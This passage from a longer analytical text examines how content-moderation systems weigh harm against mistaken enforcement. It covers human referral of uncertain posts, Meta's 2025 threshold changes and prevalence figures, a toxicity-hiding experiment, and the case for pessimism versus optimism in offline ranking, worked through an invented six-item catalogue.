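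The measure of uncertainty that best identifies divisive comments may not save the most money when used for referral. Yadav asked the commercial model whether each comment was toxic, along with narrower questions such as whether it contained a threat or an insult. The model's confidence in its main answer was no better than chance at identifying the quarter of comments that most divided the raters (AUROC 0.46). Its average uncertainty across six narrower questions was much better (0.75). But when used to choose which comments to refer, that average led to a cost of 0.542, almost the same as random referral, while confidence in the main answer led to a lower cost of 0.504.

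This contrast comes partly from how Yadav defines the probability of harm, which is the share of raters who called a comment toxic. A comment that splits the raters evenly therefore has p = 0.5, where a review does not reduce the expected loss under these penalties. When the penalty for a missed harm was only twice that for a wrongful removal, referring the divisive comments led to a lower loss. A platform that values having people decide contested cases for its own sake would also need to include that value in the calculation.

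Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to identify divisive posts from the reasons that models give. They prompted one language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, to judge each post from five perspectives: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. From each perspective, the model voted to keep or remove the post and wrote a justification. They counted the verdict as agreed if at least four votes matched, and used a text-similarity score to classify the justifications as similar or different. Combining the two measures gives four patterns, which they tested on 1,000 English posts from a hate-speech dataset that preserves each annotator's rating. They measured human disagreement as the spread of those ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

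| Pattern | Justifications | Verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agreed | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agreed | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |

Wawer and Chudziak read convergent disagreement as a sign of conflicting values, since the five versions describe the post the same way but weigh it differently. They propose sending these posts to people. Divergent disagreement may instead reflect missing context or a misreading. In one post with convergent disagreement, the writer accused "these people" of destroying everything "we" had built. The versions focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, and those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. Human raters were also split, with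 a disagreement of 0.82. Wawer and Chudziak note that the disagreement could equally have arisen because nobody knew who "these people" were.

The four patterns picked out the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement with an AUROC of 0.72. The vote split alone reached 0.66, and a classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement reached 0.73. Two other base models gave similar results. The advantage disappeared when all five versions had the same prompt, so it came from the different perspectives.

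Human disagreement in the table varies mostly with whether the verdicts agreed. It averaged about 0.38 where they agreed and 0.74 where they split. In both cases, human disagreement was higher when the justifications were similar. This does not fit the proposal to automate decisions that show convergent agreement, because people disagreed more about those posts than about posts with divergent agreement. However, 41 posts are too few to be sure.

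Referring only the 127 posts with convergent disagreement gives a decision coverage of 87 percent, but the system then decides 635 posts on which people disagreed almost as much. Referring those as well cuts coverage to 24 percent. The sample was stratified, so these percentages would be different in ordinary traffic.

The study predicts disagreement and does not test whether referral leads to better decisions. Such signals may also fail on new data. When Yadav applied the narrower questions to posts from the same hate-speech dataset, their AUROC for finding human disagreement fell to 0.52.

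Bachar and colleagues take a more direct approach by letting the language model answer that the evidence is inconclusive, as when a video has no transcript, or that the rule is inconclusive. They propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with inconclusive rules to revise the rules or retrain the model. Removing these answers and the other abstention flags raised referral costs for several models, so the flags help to predict errors. They did not check whether the model gave the right reason for abstaining.

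### The default while a post waits

Human review is scarce. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Referring 0.1 percent of those posts would give each reviewer 4,000 a month. Posts therefore wait in a queue, and the platform must show or hide them until a reviewer reaches them. Showing a post exposes users to possible harm, while hiding it reduces the creator's reach even if the reviewer later approves it.

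According to a May 2024 copy of TikTok's *content moderation* page, automated systems check each upload and make the video available to view if they find no violation. If they find a potential violation, they pass the video to the safety team or remove it. Sportskeeda's *Why are TikTok posts being 'shadowbanned' and placed 'under review'?* reports that videos under review stay hidden for anything from an hour to a few days, so their creators lose the early hours in which the videos could have drawn the most viewers. This is weaker evidence because Sportskeeda is an entertainment site.

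According to TikTok's *Content violations and bans*, a video may also go to review later, when it gains popularity or when someone reports it. By then, viewers have already been exposed to the risk. Reviewers can remove the video or make it ineligible for the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations. A platform could also apply the second restriction by default while a video awaits review, leaving it on its creator's page but not recommending it. This would leave viewers with some of the risk and the creator with a smaller audience during the wait.

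Waiting also changes which posts are worth referring. Suppose a fifth of a post's views would fall within the waiting time, and that harm and lost reach are both proportional to views. With the earlier costs, waiting adds 0.2 × 5p to the cost of reviewing a visible post and 0.2 × (1 − p) to the cost of reviewing a hidden one. If the platform picks the cheaper default for each post, hiding it when p is above 1/6, the range worth referring narrows from 0.10–0.50 to 0.125–0.375. If two fifths of the views fall within the wait, no post is worth referring. For a post with p = 0.15, a wait that covers a fifth of its views adds 0.15 in harm to viewers if the post stays visible, or 0.17 in lost reach for the creator if it is hidden.

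Lykouris and Weng design a referral rule that accounts for the queue of posts awaiting human review. It refers a post when the expected loss from an automatic decision, over the time people would still view the post, outweighs the delay that referring it would cause to other posts. The rule estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so it refers fewer posts when the queue is long. In simulations, it did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

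In Lykouris and Weng's model, the classifier gets labels only for posts that people review, so its errors on kinds of posts it never refers cannot be corrected. They therefore reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions, even if the post is not otherwise worth reviewing.

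## Facebook's choices between harm, engagement and mistaken enforcement

Lykouris and Weng tested their referral rule in simulations, whereas Facebook has had to decide on live traffic what to do with posts that a model only suspects of being harmful. Two of its decisions are partly public. In 2020 it weakened a demotion that had reduced use of the site, and in 2025 its parent company, Meta, began to require more confidence before acting against a post. Both cases involve harm directly, so we don't need to draw an analogy from clicks, but the evidence comes from press reports and Meta's measurements of its own work.

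### The "bad for the world" model

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes several tests that a Facebook team called "P(Bad for the World)". The company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts in the news feed. It shared what it had learned on the company's internal network in November 2020.

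In early tests, objectionable posts became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company counts each opening as a session, and its executives watch that number closely. In its summary, the team called the results good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

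Roose and colleagues give no sizes for these effects, but the way ranking works may explain why weakly demoting many posts can reduce engagement less than strongly demoting a few. Suppose a demotion subtracts d from a post's score. The post then loses its place only to a competitor that was less than d behind, so each swap loses at most d in predicted engagement. If the gaps between suspect posts and their competitors are spread evenly over a range wider than d, the number of swaps is proportional to d and the average loss per swap is d/2, so the total loss is proportional to d². Halving the demotion and applying it to one and a half times as many posts gives 75 percent as many swaps, but only 37.5 percent of the engagement loss. The added posts are probably less harmful on average, so the platform would give up more than a quarter of the reduction in harm. The remaining engagement loss might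 also be too small for a test to detect.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that no change to the news feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That doesn't rule out the fall in sessions as one reason among several. He also said that the people who had talked to the reporters had no decision-making authority.

Facebook also built a model to demote "hate bait", meaning posts that don't strictly break the hate-speech rules but provoke many hateful comments. It used the model on groups but not on pages. Two people with knowledge of the discussions said the policy team had found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, denied that the company had made this choice because of politics or lost usage. He said that the model could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and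 that hostile users could cut a page's reach by spamming it with toxic ones. The coordinated reporters in the Kuaishou simulations exploited a similar weakness, because users can raise a harm estimate that depends on what they do.

### Who bears the errors

A platform can use the same classifier to demote posts on weak evidence or to wait for strong evidence. Suppose a classifier gives accurate probabilities and sorts 3,000 suspect posts into three equal groups.

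| Probability of a violation | Violating posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 950 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 700 | 300 |
| 0.40 | 400 | 600 |

One platform removes the first two groups and demotes the third, halving its views. It wrongly removes 350 harmless posts and halves the audience of another 600. Another platform removes only the first group and demotes nothing. It wrongly removes 50 posts, and mistakes make up 5 percent of its removals instead of 17.5 percent. But 1,100 violating posts reach their full audience there, while only 400 stay up on the first platform, with half their views. The first platform's errors mostly affect people who wrote harmless posts, while the second's mostly affect viewers and the targets of abuse.

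A platform that demotes whatever might violate its rules acts on ĥ + κσ, and one that demands more confidence acts on something closer to ĥ − κσ. Suppose a post has an estimated probability of violation ĥ = 0.60, with a standard deviation σ = 0.15, and the platform acts at 0.70. With κ = 1, the first rule demotes the post because the upper bound is 0.75, while the second leaves it alone because the lower bound is 0.45. The second rule uses an optimistic estimate of harm to viewers and a pessimistic estimate of harm to authors. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, if no reviewers are available, a removal threshold of 0.95 suits a platform that considers a wrongful removal 19 times as bad as a missed violation. A threshold of 0.70 implies a ratio of about 2.3.

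### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta moved towards the second rule. Its executive Joel Kaplan wrote in a post called "More speech, fewer mistakes": "We also demote too much content that our systems predict might violate our standards" (quoted in Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*). He said Meta was getting rid of most of these demotions and would require greater confidence for the rest, but didn't say which ones would go. Platformer later reported that Meta had stopped slowing the spread of misinformation in the United States.

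According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded its actions against large spam attacks. Meta audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more signals, and raised the thresholds for automatic removal. In some cases it also required several layers of review. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on people to report a post before it acted.

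Meta made an exception for teenagers, saying it would keep hiding bullying and some other harmful content from them without waiting for reports. The company is therefore more cautious with some users than others, as the livestream platform was when it demoted uncertain streams only for occasional viewers.

### Fewer mistakes and more violent content

Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a fall of more than 75 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave global figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, of above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram,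 according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80 to 90 percent.

Meta tracks harm by estimating prevalence, which is how often content that breaks its rules appears on the platform. Prevalence stayed roughly level in most categories. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook, whose measured prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half. The table combines the quarterly reports with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

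| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | increase of unstated size | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted proactive detection |
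| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The entry for April to June 2025 is the best evidence that stricter thresholds let more harm through, because Meta attributes the rise to its own changes and had little reason to invent that explanation. Meta also said it had since acted to counter the increase.

The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. This was no higher than the 0.08 percent reported in *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (Rosen, 2022). Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of violent content on Instagram rose from 0.09–0.10 percent to 0.14–0.15 percent, which Meta attributed to real-world events. Over the same period, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent.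 Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in its enforcement.

A platform can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. When Meta adjusted its detection of violent content in late 2025, the prevalence of that content fell by about 0.04 percentage points. Meta's overall rate of mistakes stayed the same, except when a bug briefly more than doubled false positives. In the example with three groups, a better classifier would move violating posts from the middle group to the top one and harmless posts to the bottom one, so the same threshold would catch more violating posts with fewer mistakes.

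### Why the figures don't isolate the threshold

Meta changed its rules at the same time as its thresholds. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes that the company rewrote its hate-speech policies to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Posts that Meta now allows no longer count towards prevalence, however many people see them.

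The causes of the fall in Facebook's enforcement against hate speech are hard to separate. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, Facebook removed 5.8 million items in the last quarter of 2024 and acted on 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79 percent. Engadget gives 3.4 million for the first quarter of 2025, then the lowest since 2018. Looser rules, higher thresholds and greater reliance on user reports could each have contributed. When an Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, for a plausible explanation in July 2026, he said he didn't know and did not want to speculate.

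The way Meta measures prevalence changed too. The company estimates it by labelling samples of content, so better-trained labellers can find more violations in an unchanged feed. Meta gave this as the main reason for the increases of late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave the same explanation for an earlier rise in violent content. Some of the tripling may therefore reflect better labelling rather than more violations. In March 2026, Meta said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. If the models that detect violations make the same mistakes as the models that measure what remains, both will miss some violating posts, and measured prevalence will be too low.

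The figures also cover different places. Meta's first reports on mistakes were about the United States, while the prevalence figures appear to cover the whole platform. If a tenth of all views were American, and prevalence doubled from 0.065 to 0.13 percent in the United States but stayed at 0.065 percent elsewhere, the global figure would rise only to about 0.072 percent.

No published figure covers the dropped demotions, the part of the change that most resembles a harm term in a ranking score. Precision counts only removals, so it would not include harmless posts that Meta had wrongly demoted, before or after the change. There is also no prevalence figure for misinformation. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not provide one in the way it does for bullying and other violations of its standards.

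### Critics and Meta's defence

SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that Meta makes fewer mistakes because it looks for fewer violations. Social Media Today, a trade news site, similarly objects that Meta lets through content its systems could detect and presents this as a benefit.

Meta's figures allow a rough check. Suppose that 15 percent of removals were mistakes in December 2024, the middle of Meta's range, and 10 percent were mistakes in 2025. If the number of removals had stayed the same, mistakes would have fallen by a third. For mistakes to fall by 75 percent, removals must also have dropped by about 62 percent. If the starting share was 20 percent, halving both the error rate and the number of removals gives the same 75 percent fall. If it was 10 percent, the whole fall came from removing less. This calculation mixes American and global figures, but it suggests that SMEX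 is right about much of the improvement. Authors benefit when their harmless posts stay up, whether Meta judged the posts better or never looked at them.

Other critics focus on the harm. In March 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* warned that enforcement could stop in 97 percent of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. Meta's prevalence figures show no general surge, but they are inconclusive for hate speech because Meta changed its rules on it. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested what happens when users report posts. According to the Jerusalem Post, the group found in April 2026 that Instagram had failed to remove 93 percent of the hateful and extremist content that the group's researchers reported. This is a serious objection to a policy that depends on reports, although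 the percentage depends on which posts the researchers chose, and Meta's rules may allow some of them.

Meta says in its defence that it has to balance missing violations, if enforcement is too narrow, against subjecting too many people to frustrating mistakes, if it is too broad. Good told the commission that acting on reports is less prone to over-enforcement than searching for violations. He agreed that Meta may leave up content that nobody reports, but said the company monitors this carefully.

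He also said that after October 7, Jewish communities told him that Meta had removed their posts speaking out against antisemitism. The people whose posts are removed can therefore also be the targets of abuse. A higher threshold for removal protects such a group's posts but exposes it to more abuse, and an average over all users doesn't show which effect is larger for that group.

Some outsiders accept part of Meta's case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of them had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would loosen its restrictions uniformly, not only on contested American political topics.

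Higher thresholds for posts have not ended complaints about wrongful enforcement. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that appeals often went only to more AI. Meta's published precision describes removed content, so a figure of 91 percent is weak evidence of how often the company bans the wrong person.

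### The experiment that hid toxic posts

Facebook's tests in 2020 suggested that people use a platform less when it shows them fewer objectionable posts. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this from outside the platforms in a preregistered study using a browser extension. The researchers asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install it, according to a summary by one of them, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025).

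The researchers randomly assigned users to two groups. The extension hid toxic text from one group for six weeks and hid nothing from the other. In a 2023 draft, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reported that a classifier labelled 6.6 percent of the displayed content as toxic.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced the number of advertisements people saw, the time they spent on social media and other measures of engagement. The users' own posts also became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, toxicity aroused people's curiosity, and engaging content did not necessarily make them better off. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* concludes that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement.

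A platform choosing a caution coefficient κ can't tell from a fall in engagement alone whether the filter is overcautious. Engagement can fall because the filter hides harmless posts that people like, or because it correctly hides toxic posts that hold their attention. If toxic posts hold attention better, hiding one reduces engagement more than hiding a harmless post does. A team that tuned κ on engagement alone might then prefer a filter that hides harmless posts to one that hides toxic ones. To find out which kind of post the filter is hiding, the team has to check samples of the hidden posts by hand.

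The experiment could not measure the damage from overcaution across a platform, because the extension changed only what its own users saw. An overcautious filter would catch much more than the 6.6 percent of content that the classifier labelled toxic. The additional posts would be mostly harmless, and their authors would lose readers.

The loss of engagement could also be smaller on a real platform. The extension hid posts after the platform had chosen them, whereas a ranking system would replace them with the next-best ones. The control group had no posts hidden, so some of the fall in use may have come from having fewer posts to read rather than from lower toxicity. The survey result on curiosity suggests that toxicity itself also mattered.

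A score for individual items leaves out the benefit of users' own posts becoming less toxic. Suppose each toxic post that people see leads them to write 0.2 more toxic posts on average, and those have the same effect in turn. Hiding one toxic post then reduces the total people see by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, counting the hidden one. A harm term that predicts only whether a viewer will report the item omits the extra 0.25. It also omits any effect on whether people stay with the platform for years, which a six-week experiment is too short to measure.

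## What caution costs, worked on a catalogue of six items

The public figures on Facebook and Instagram don't include estimates for individual posts, so outsiders can't work out how a margin for uncertainty changed the ranking. This section uses an invented catalogue of six items to show the downside of such a margin. The harm weight λ is 1, and there are three places to fill.

| Item | Engagement | Harm | Standard deviation of harm | Score, κ = 0 | Score, κ = 1 | Score, κ = 2 |
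|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Without a margin, the system shows A, B and E. At κ = 1 it shows the same three, though E leads D by only 0.01. D replaces E at a κ of about 1.09, and F replaces B at about 1.78. Elsewhere in the range, raising κ doesn't change which items are shown.

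| Rule | Items shown | Engagement | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 or κ = 1 | A, B, E | 1.75 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| κ = 1.5 | A, B, D | 1.55 | 0.12 | 1.43 |
| κ = 2 | A, D, F | 1.35 | 0.08 | 1.27 |
| Withhold items with a deviation above 0.05 | A, C, D | 1.65 | 0.37 | 1.28 |

Withholding the uncertain items nearly doubles the estimated harm. The filter removes B and E, and C fills one of the empty places because its harm estimate, though high, has low uncertainty. C scores only 0.01 higher than F, so a λ of 1.04 would have kept it out. A more robust filter withholds any item whose upper bound ĥ + σ exceeds 0.20, which removes C and E and leaves A, B and D. Filling the empty places from a stock of safe replacements would also keep C out.

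A penalty on the variance has the same fault. With a coefficient of 20, it subtracts 0.20 from B's score and 0.29 from E's but less than 0.01 from C's, and the system again shows A, C and D. Squaring makes small deviations negligible, so the penalty barely lowers the score of an item known to be harmful.

To apply a conservative objective, we also need to know how often the old system showed each item. If the deviations are ordinary counting errors, it showed A about 475 times, C about 525, B about five and E about six, out of some 1,300 views for the whole catalogue. With an α of 0.002 and a policy that shows A, B and E equally often, the conservative Q-learning loss, with its sign reversed for harm, raises B's predicted harm by about 0.18 and E's by about 0.14, and hardly changes A's. These changes are roughly the margins that a κ between 1 and 2 would add.

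### The break-even

Suppose the harm estimates are still right on average for the selected items, and the platform values harm linearly, so twice the harm counts twice as much. Moving from κ = 0 to κ = 2 then lowers the expected net value by 18 percent, from 1.55 to 1.27. Three items picked at random would have an expected net value of 1.385, so the cautious list is worse than a random one by the platform's own estimates.

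In return, the platform gets a more certain estimate of total harm. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of total harm is about 0.16 for A, B and E but about 0.02 for A, D and F.

κ = 2 breaks even only if the true harm of B and E totals 0.43, which is 0.28 above the estimated 0.15. The 0.28 is the combined loss from two replacements. Replacing E with D loses 0.12, so it is worthwhile only if E's harm is underestimated by more than one standard deviation. Replacing B with F loses 0.16, and B's harm would have to be underestimated by 1.6 standard deviations to make up for that.

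Selection bias could make up some of that. Suppose true harms in the wider catalogue average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction then raises B's estimate from 0.05 to 0.075 and leaves E's at 0.10. That adds 0.025, less than a tenth of the break-even amount. The correction would add the full 0.28 only if items like B and E had an average harm of about one third. This might be true of uploads from accounts with a record of violations, but it is unlikely for ordinary new videos. A platform that knew the average for such accounts could rank by the corrected estimates, without κ.

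Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*. Ranking by the corrected estimate suits a platform that wants the best average result over many problems, while pessimism protects against the worst case. In a simulation in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), the policy without a margin did better on average than the pessimistic one. However, the simulation drew its problems from the prior the method assumed, and a platform rarely knows its prior that well.

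Caution can also be worthwhile without any bias, if large harms count more than proportionally. Suppose the platform counts a harm of h as h + ch². The average of h² is ĥ² + σ², so uncertainty adds cσ² to the average harm counted. D replaces E once c exceeds about 5, and F replaces B once c exceeds about 13. With c at 13, a harm of 0.30 counts as 1.47, almost five times as much.

Whether such a steep penalty is reasonable depends on the harm. If h is the chance that a viewer files a report, a video with an uncertain estimate of 5 percent draws as many reports on average as one known to be at 5 percent. The extra penalty makes sense if 1,000 injuries from one video are worse than 1,000 injuries from 1,000 videos, as they might be when a dangerous stunt spreads through a school.

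### The theoretical case for pessimism

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derive pessimism from an asymmetry between two kinds of error. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, f̂(x) its estimate, and x\* the truly best option. The loss from choosing the option with the highest estimate is at most

min [ (f(x\*) − f(x)) + (f(x) − f̂(x)) ] + max [ f̂(x) − f(x) ]

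where the minimum and the maximum are each over all options. The first part is small if there is at least one good option that the estimates don't rate much too low. The second part is small only if the estimates rate no option much too high. In a ranking score, an item rates too high when its harm estimate is too low. One such item can spoil the choice, while dozens of harmless items with exaggerated harm do little damage as long as one good item keeps a fair estimate.

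Buckman and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 options. One gives a reward 99 percent of the time and has 10,000 records, and the other 999 give a reward 1 percent of the time and have one record each. Some of the 999 will almost certainly have given a reward on their only trial, so their average is 1, and a rule that picks the highest average chooses one of them. A rule that picks the highest lower bound chooses the right option almost every time. If the outcome is harm instead of reward, the 999 are items that hurt nearly everyone who sees them, and about ten of them have a clean record because the only person who has seen them was unharmed.

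Their bound for pessimistic methods has a setting a that runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism). Apart from the shortfall of the good policy used for comparison, the bound is

(1 + a) · (uncertainty about the good policy) + (1 − a) · (largest uncertainty about any policy)

Buckman and colleagues add that the best setting generally lies between the extremes. The bound alone can't show this, because uncertainty about one policy is never larger than the largest uncertainty about any policy. Raising the pessimism setting a therefore never raises the bound, which is lowest at full pessimism. An intermediate setting can still do better in practice because the bound describes a worst case that may not occur.

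Buckman and colleagues also note that subtracting the same large constant from every estimate "would achieve nothing".

Their experiments used a small grid world and four simplified Atari games, and included no harm term. In the games, plain estimates did well on logs from varied behaviour and badly on logs from a single near-optimal player. The pessimistic method copied the near-optimal player and improved somewhat when the logs were more varied. In Freeway, it barely improved on imitation, while plain estimates came close to the best possible score on logs of moderately varied play.

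### The result that all three rules are near-optimal

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict this. It concludes that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all nearly minimax optimal, meaning that their worst-case loss is close to the smallest possible.

The result holds under specific conditions. There are k options and the rule picks one of them. Each option has a fixed number n of independent records, a true mean between 0 and 1, and outcomes that rarely stray far from the mean. The rule picks the option with the highest value of

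average + a/√n

where a is negative for pessimism, zero for plain estimates and positive for optimism, and its size is at most √(2 ln(k/δ)) for a small error probability δ. The expected loss is then at most 12√(ln(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of records for the least observed option. No rule can have a worst case better than a constant times √(1/n_min), so all of these rules are within a logarithmic factor of the best.

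The standard is weak because the least observed option determines the worst case for every rule. With six options, the bound falls below 0.10 only when each has about 70,000 records. B and E have about five each, so the guarantee is not useful for them.

Xiao and colleagues show that the rules differ greatly in particular cases. A pessimistic rule does well when the log covers at least one good option thoroughly. An optimistic rule does well when there is a good option and the log covers everything worse than it. Plain estimates carry a guarantee only if the log covers both a good option and everything worse. If the catalogue's estimates are exactly right, the two best items, B and E, are the least observed and the other four are well measured, which favours optimism. Pessimism is the better choice if B and E are in fact the worst items.

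No rule is best in every case. For any rule that is nearly minimax optimal, Xiao and colleagues construct a case in which its loss is many times that of another such rule, and this ratio grows without limit as data accumulate. But they give a reason to favour pessimism when there are many options. Suppose chance decides which options are well measured. If four of six are, the upper bound on loss is smaller for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic rule in at least 14 of 15 cases. With two options and one well measured, the same formula guarantees this in only one case in two. In their simulations of actual losses, the share of cases in which pessimism was best also approached 100 percent as the number of options grew.

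A recommender has measurements for the items the old system chose to show because it expected people to click on them. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says lower bounds work well in its example partly because of this kind of selection, since the log there samples the best option often. A log from a system built for engagement may favour items like C instead.

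The two papers are compatible because they measure loss against different standards. Buckman and colleagues' guarantee, like the one for ranked lists, needs data on only one good policy, whereas plain estimates need data on every policy (*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, 2025). Xiao and colleagues' worst case includes logs with little data on the best option, where pessimism has no advantage. They also propose a standard that favours pessimism, which allows more loss when the best option's value is harder to predict. In the catalogue, A is well measured, safe and fairly engaging, but it is in every list anyway. At κ = 2, the other two places go to D and F, which are safe and dull.

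### Items that never gather data

These theories concern a single choice from a fixed log, but a platform ranks again every day. At κ = 2, B misses the list because its cautious score of 0.35 is below F's 0.37. To overtake F, B's deviation would have to fall from 0.10 to under 0.09. Two more views would be enough if B's estimated harm stayed at 0.05, but B never gets them because the margin keeps it off the list.

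If the platform shows B and it is as harmful as C, reports come in and the estimate of its harm rises. But if B is harmless and the platform withholds it, the platform gets no data to correct the estimate. Over time, most of the remaining errors are overestimates of harm for harmless items, and the popular categories keep the advantage that the Kuaishou experiments found.

Lenders face the same problem, and research papers often use them as the example. In *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021), a bank gains one unit for a repaid loan, loses one for a default, and gets zero for a refusal, after which it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a model trained only on the cases it accepts can wrongly reject a whole class of cases and never correct itself, even as new data keeps arriving.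 *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that retraining on the accepted cases doesn't help because the model's error on rejected cases can't be calculated.

The loss from caution grows the longer a system runs. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study a system that starts with a log and then learns from its own choices. In their worst case for the lower-bound rule, a system that does not pick the best option in the first round never will, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the total loss of an optimistic rule grows only with the square root of that number. Over a short period the lower-bound rule can do better, because an optimistic rule uses its first rounds on options that nobody has tried. The system has little time to make up the loss from testing a news clip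 that people watch for one day, but it may have years to do so with a song.

### What a small exploration allowance costs

A platform can break the loop by sometimes showing items that the margin excludes. Suppose it uses κ = 2 but shows A, B and E in 1 percent of lists. B and E then get 100 views each in 10,000 lists.

If the estimates are right, those 100 lists raise total harm from 800 to 812 and net value by 28. If B and E are each two standard deviations more harmful than estimated, the same lists add 56 to the harm and lower net value by 16. Either way, the platform learns which is true. With an estimated harm of 0.05, a hundred views cut B's standard deviation from 0.10 to about 0.02, and its cautious score rises to 0.51. E also returns to the list if its estimate holds up. The platform then gains 2,800 in net value on every 10,000 lists after that.

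The choice of items to explore matters. Chen and colleagues describe a common method, epsilon-greedy, which picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best option known so far. A hundred random lists from this catalogue would add about 18 to the harm, compared with 12, and give B and E only about 50 views each. Much of the added harm would come from C, about which the platform has little left to learn.

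Sentenac and colleagues use a budget to decide how much to explore. Before each round, their algorithm adds up what earlier exploration has provably gained or may have lost, subtracts the most that the next trial could plausibly lose, and adds a fixed allowance for every cautious round, past or still to come. If the total is positive, it tries the option with the highest upper bound on reward. Otherwise, it takes the option with the highest lower bound. With an allowance of zero, the algorithm is purely pessimistic, and larger allowances bring it closer to pure optimism. Sentenac and colleagues prove that it does nearly as well as the better of pure pessimism and pure optimism, whether the period of use is short or long. The proof covers only reward, but a platform could measure the budget in harm instead, so that a bad trial reduces what the system may try next.

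The best evidence that exploration is worthwhile on a real platform again concerns engagement. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports a three-month study on a short-video service with billions of users. Exploring uncertain items gave new and rarely seen videos more exposure. This changed the stock of videos, which improved users' long-term experience.

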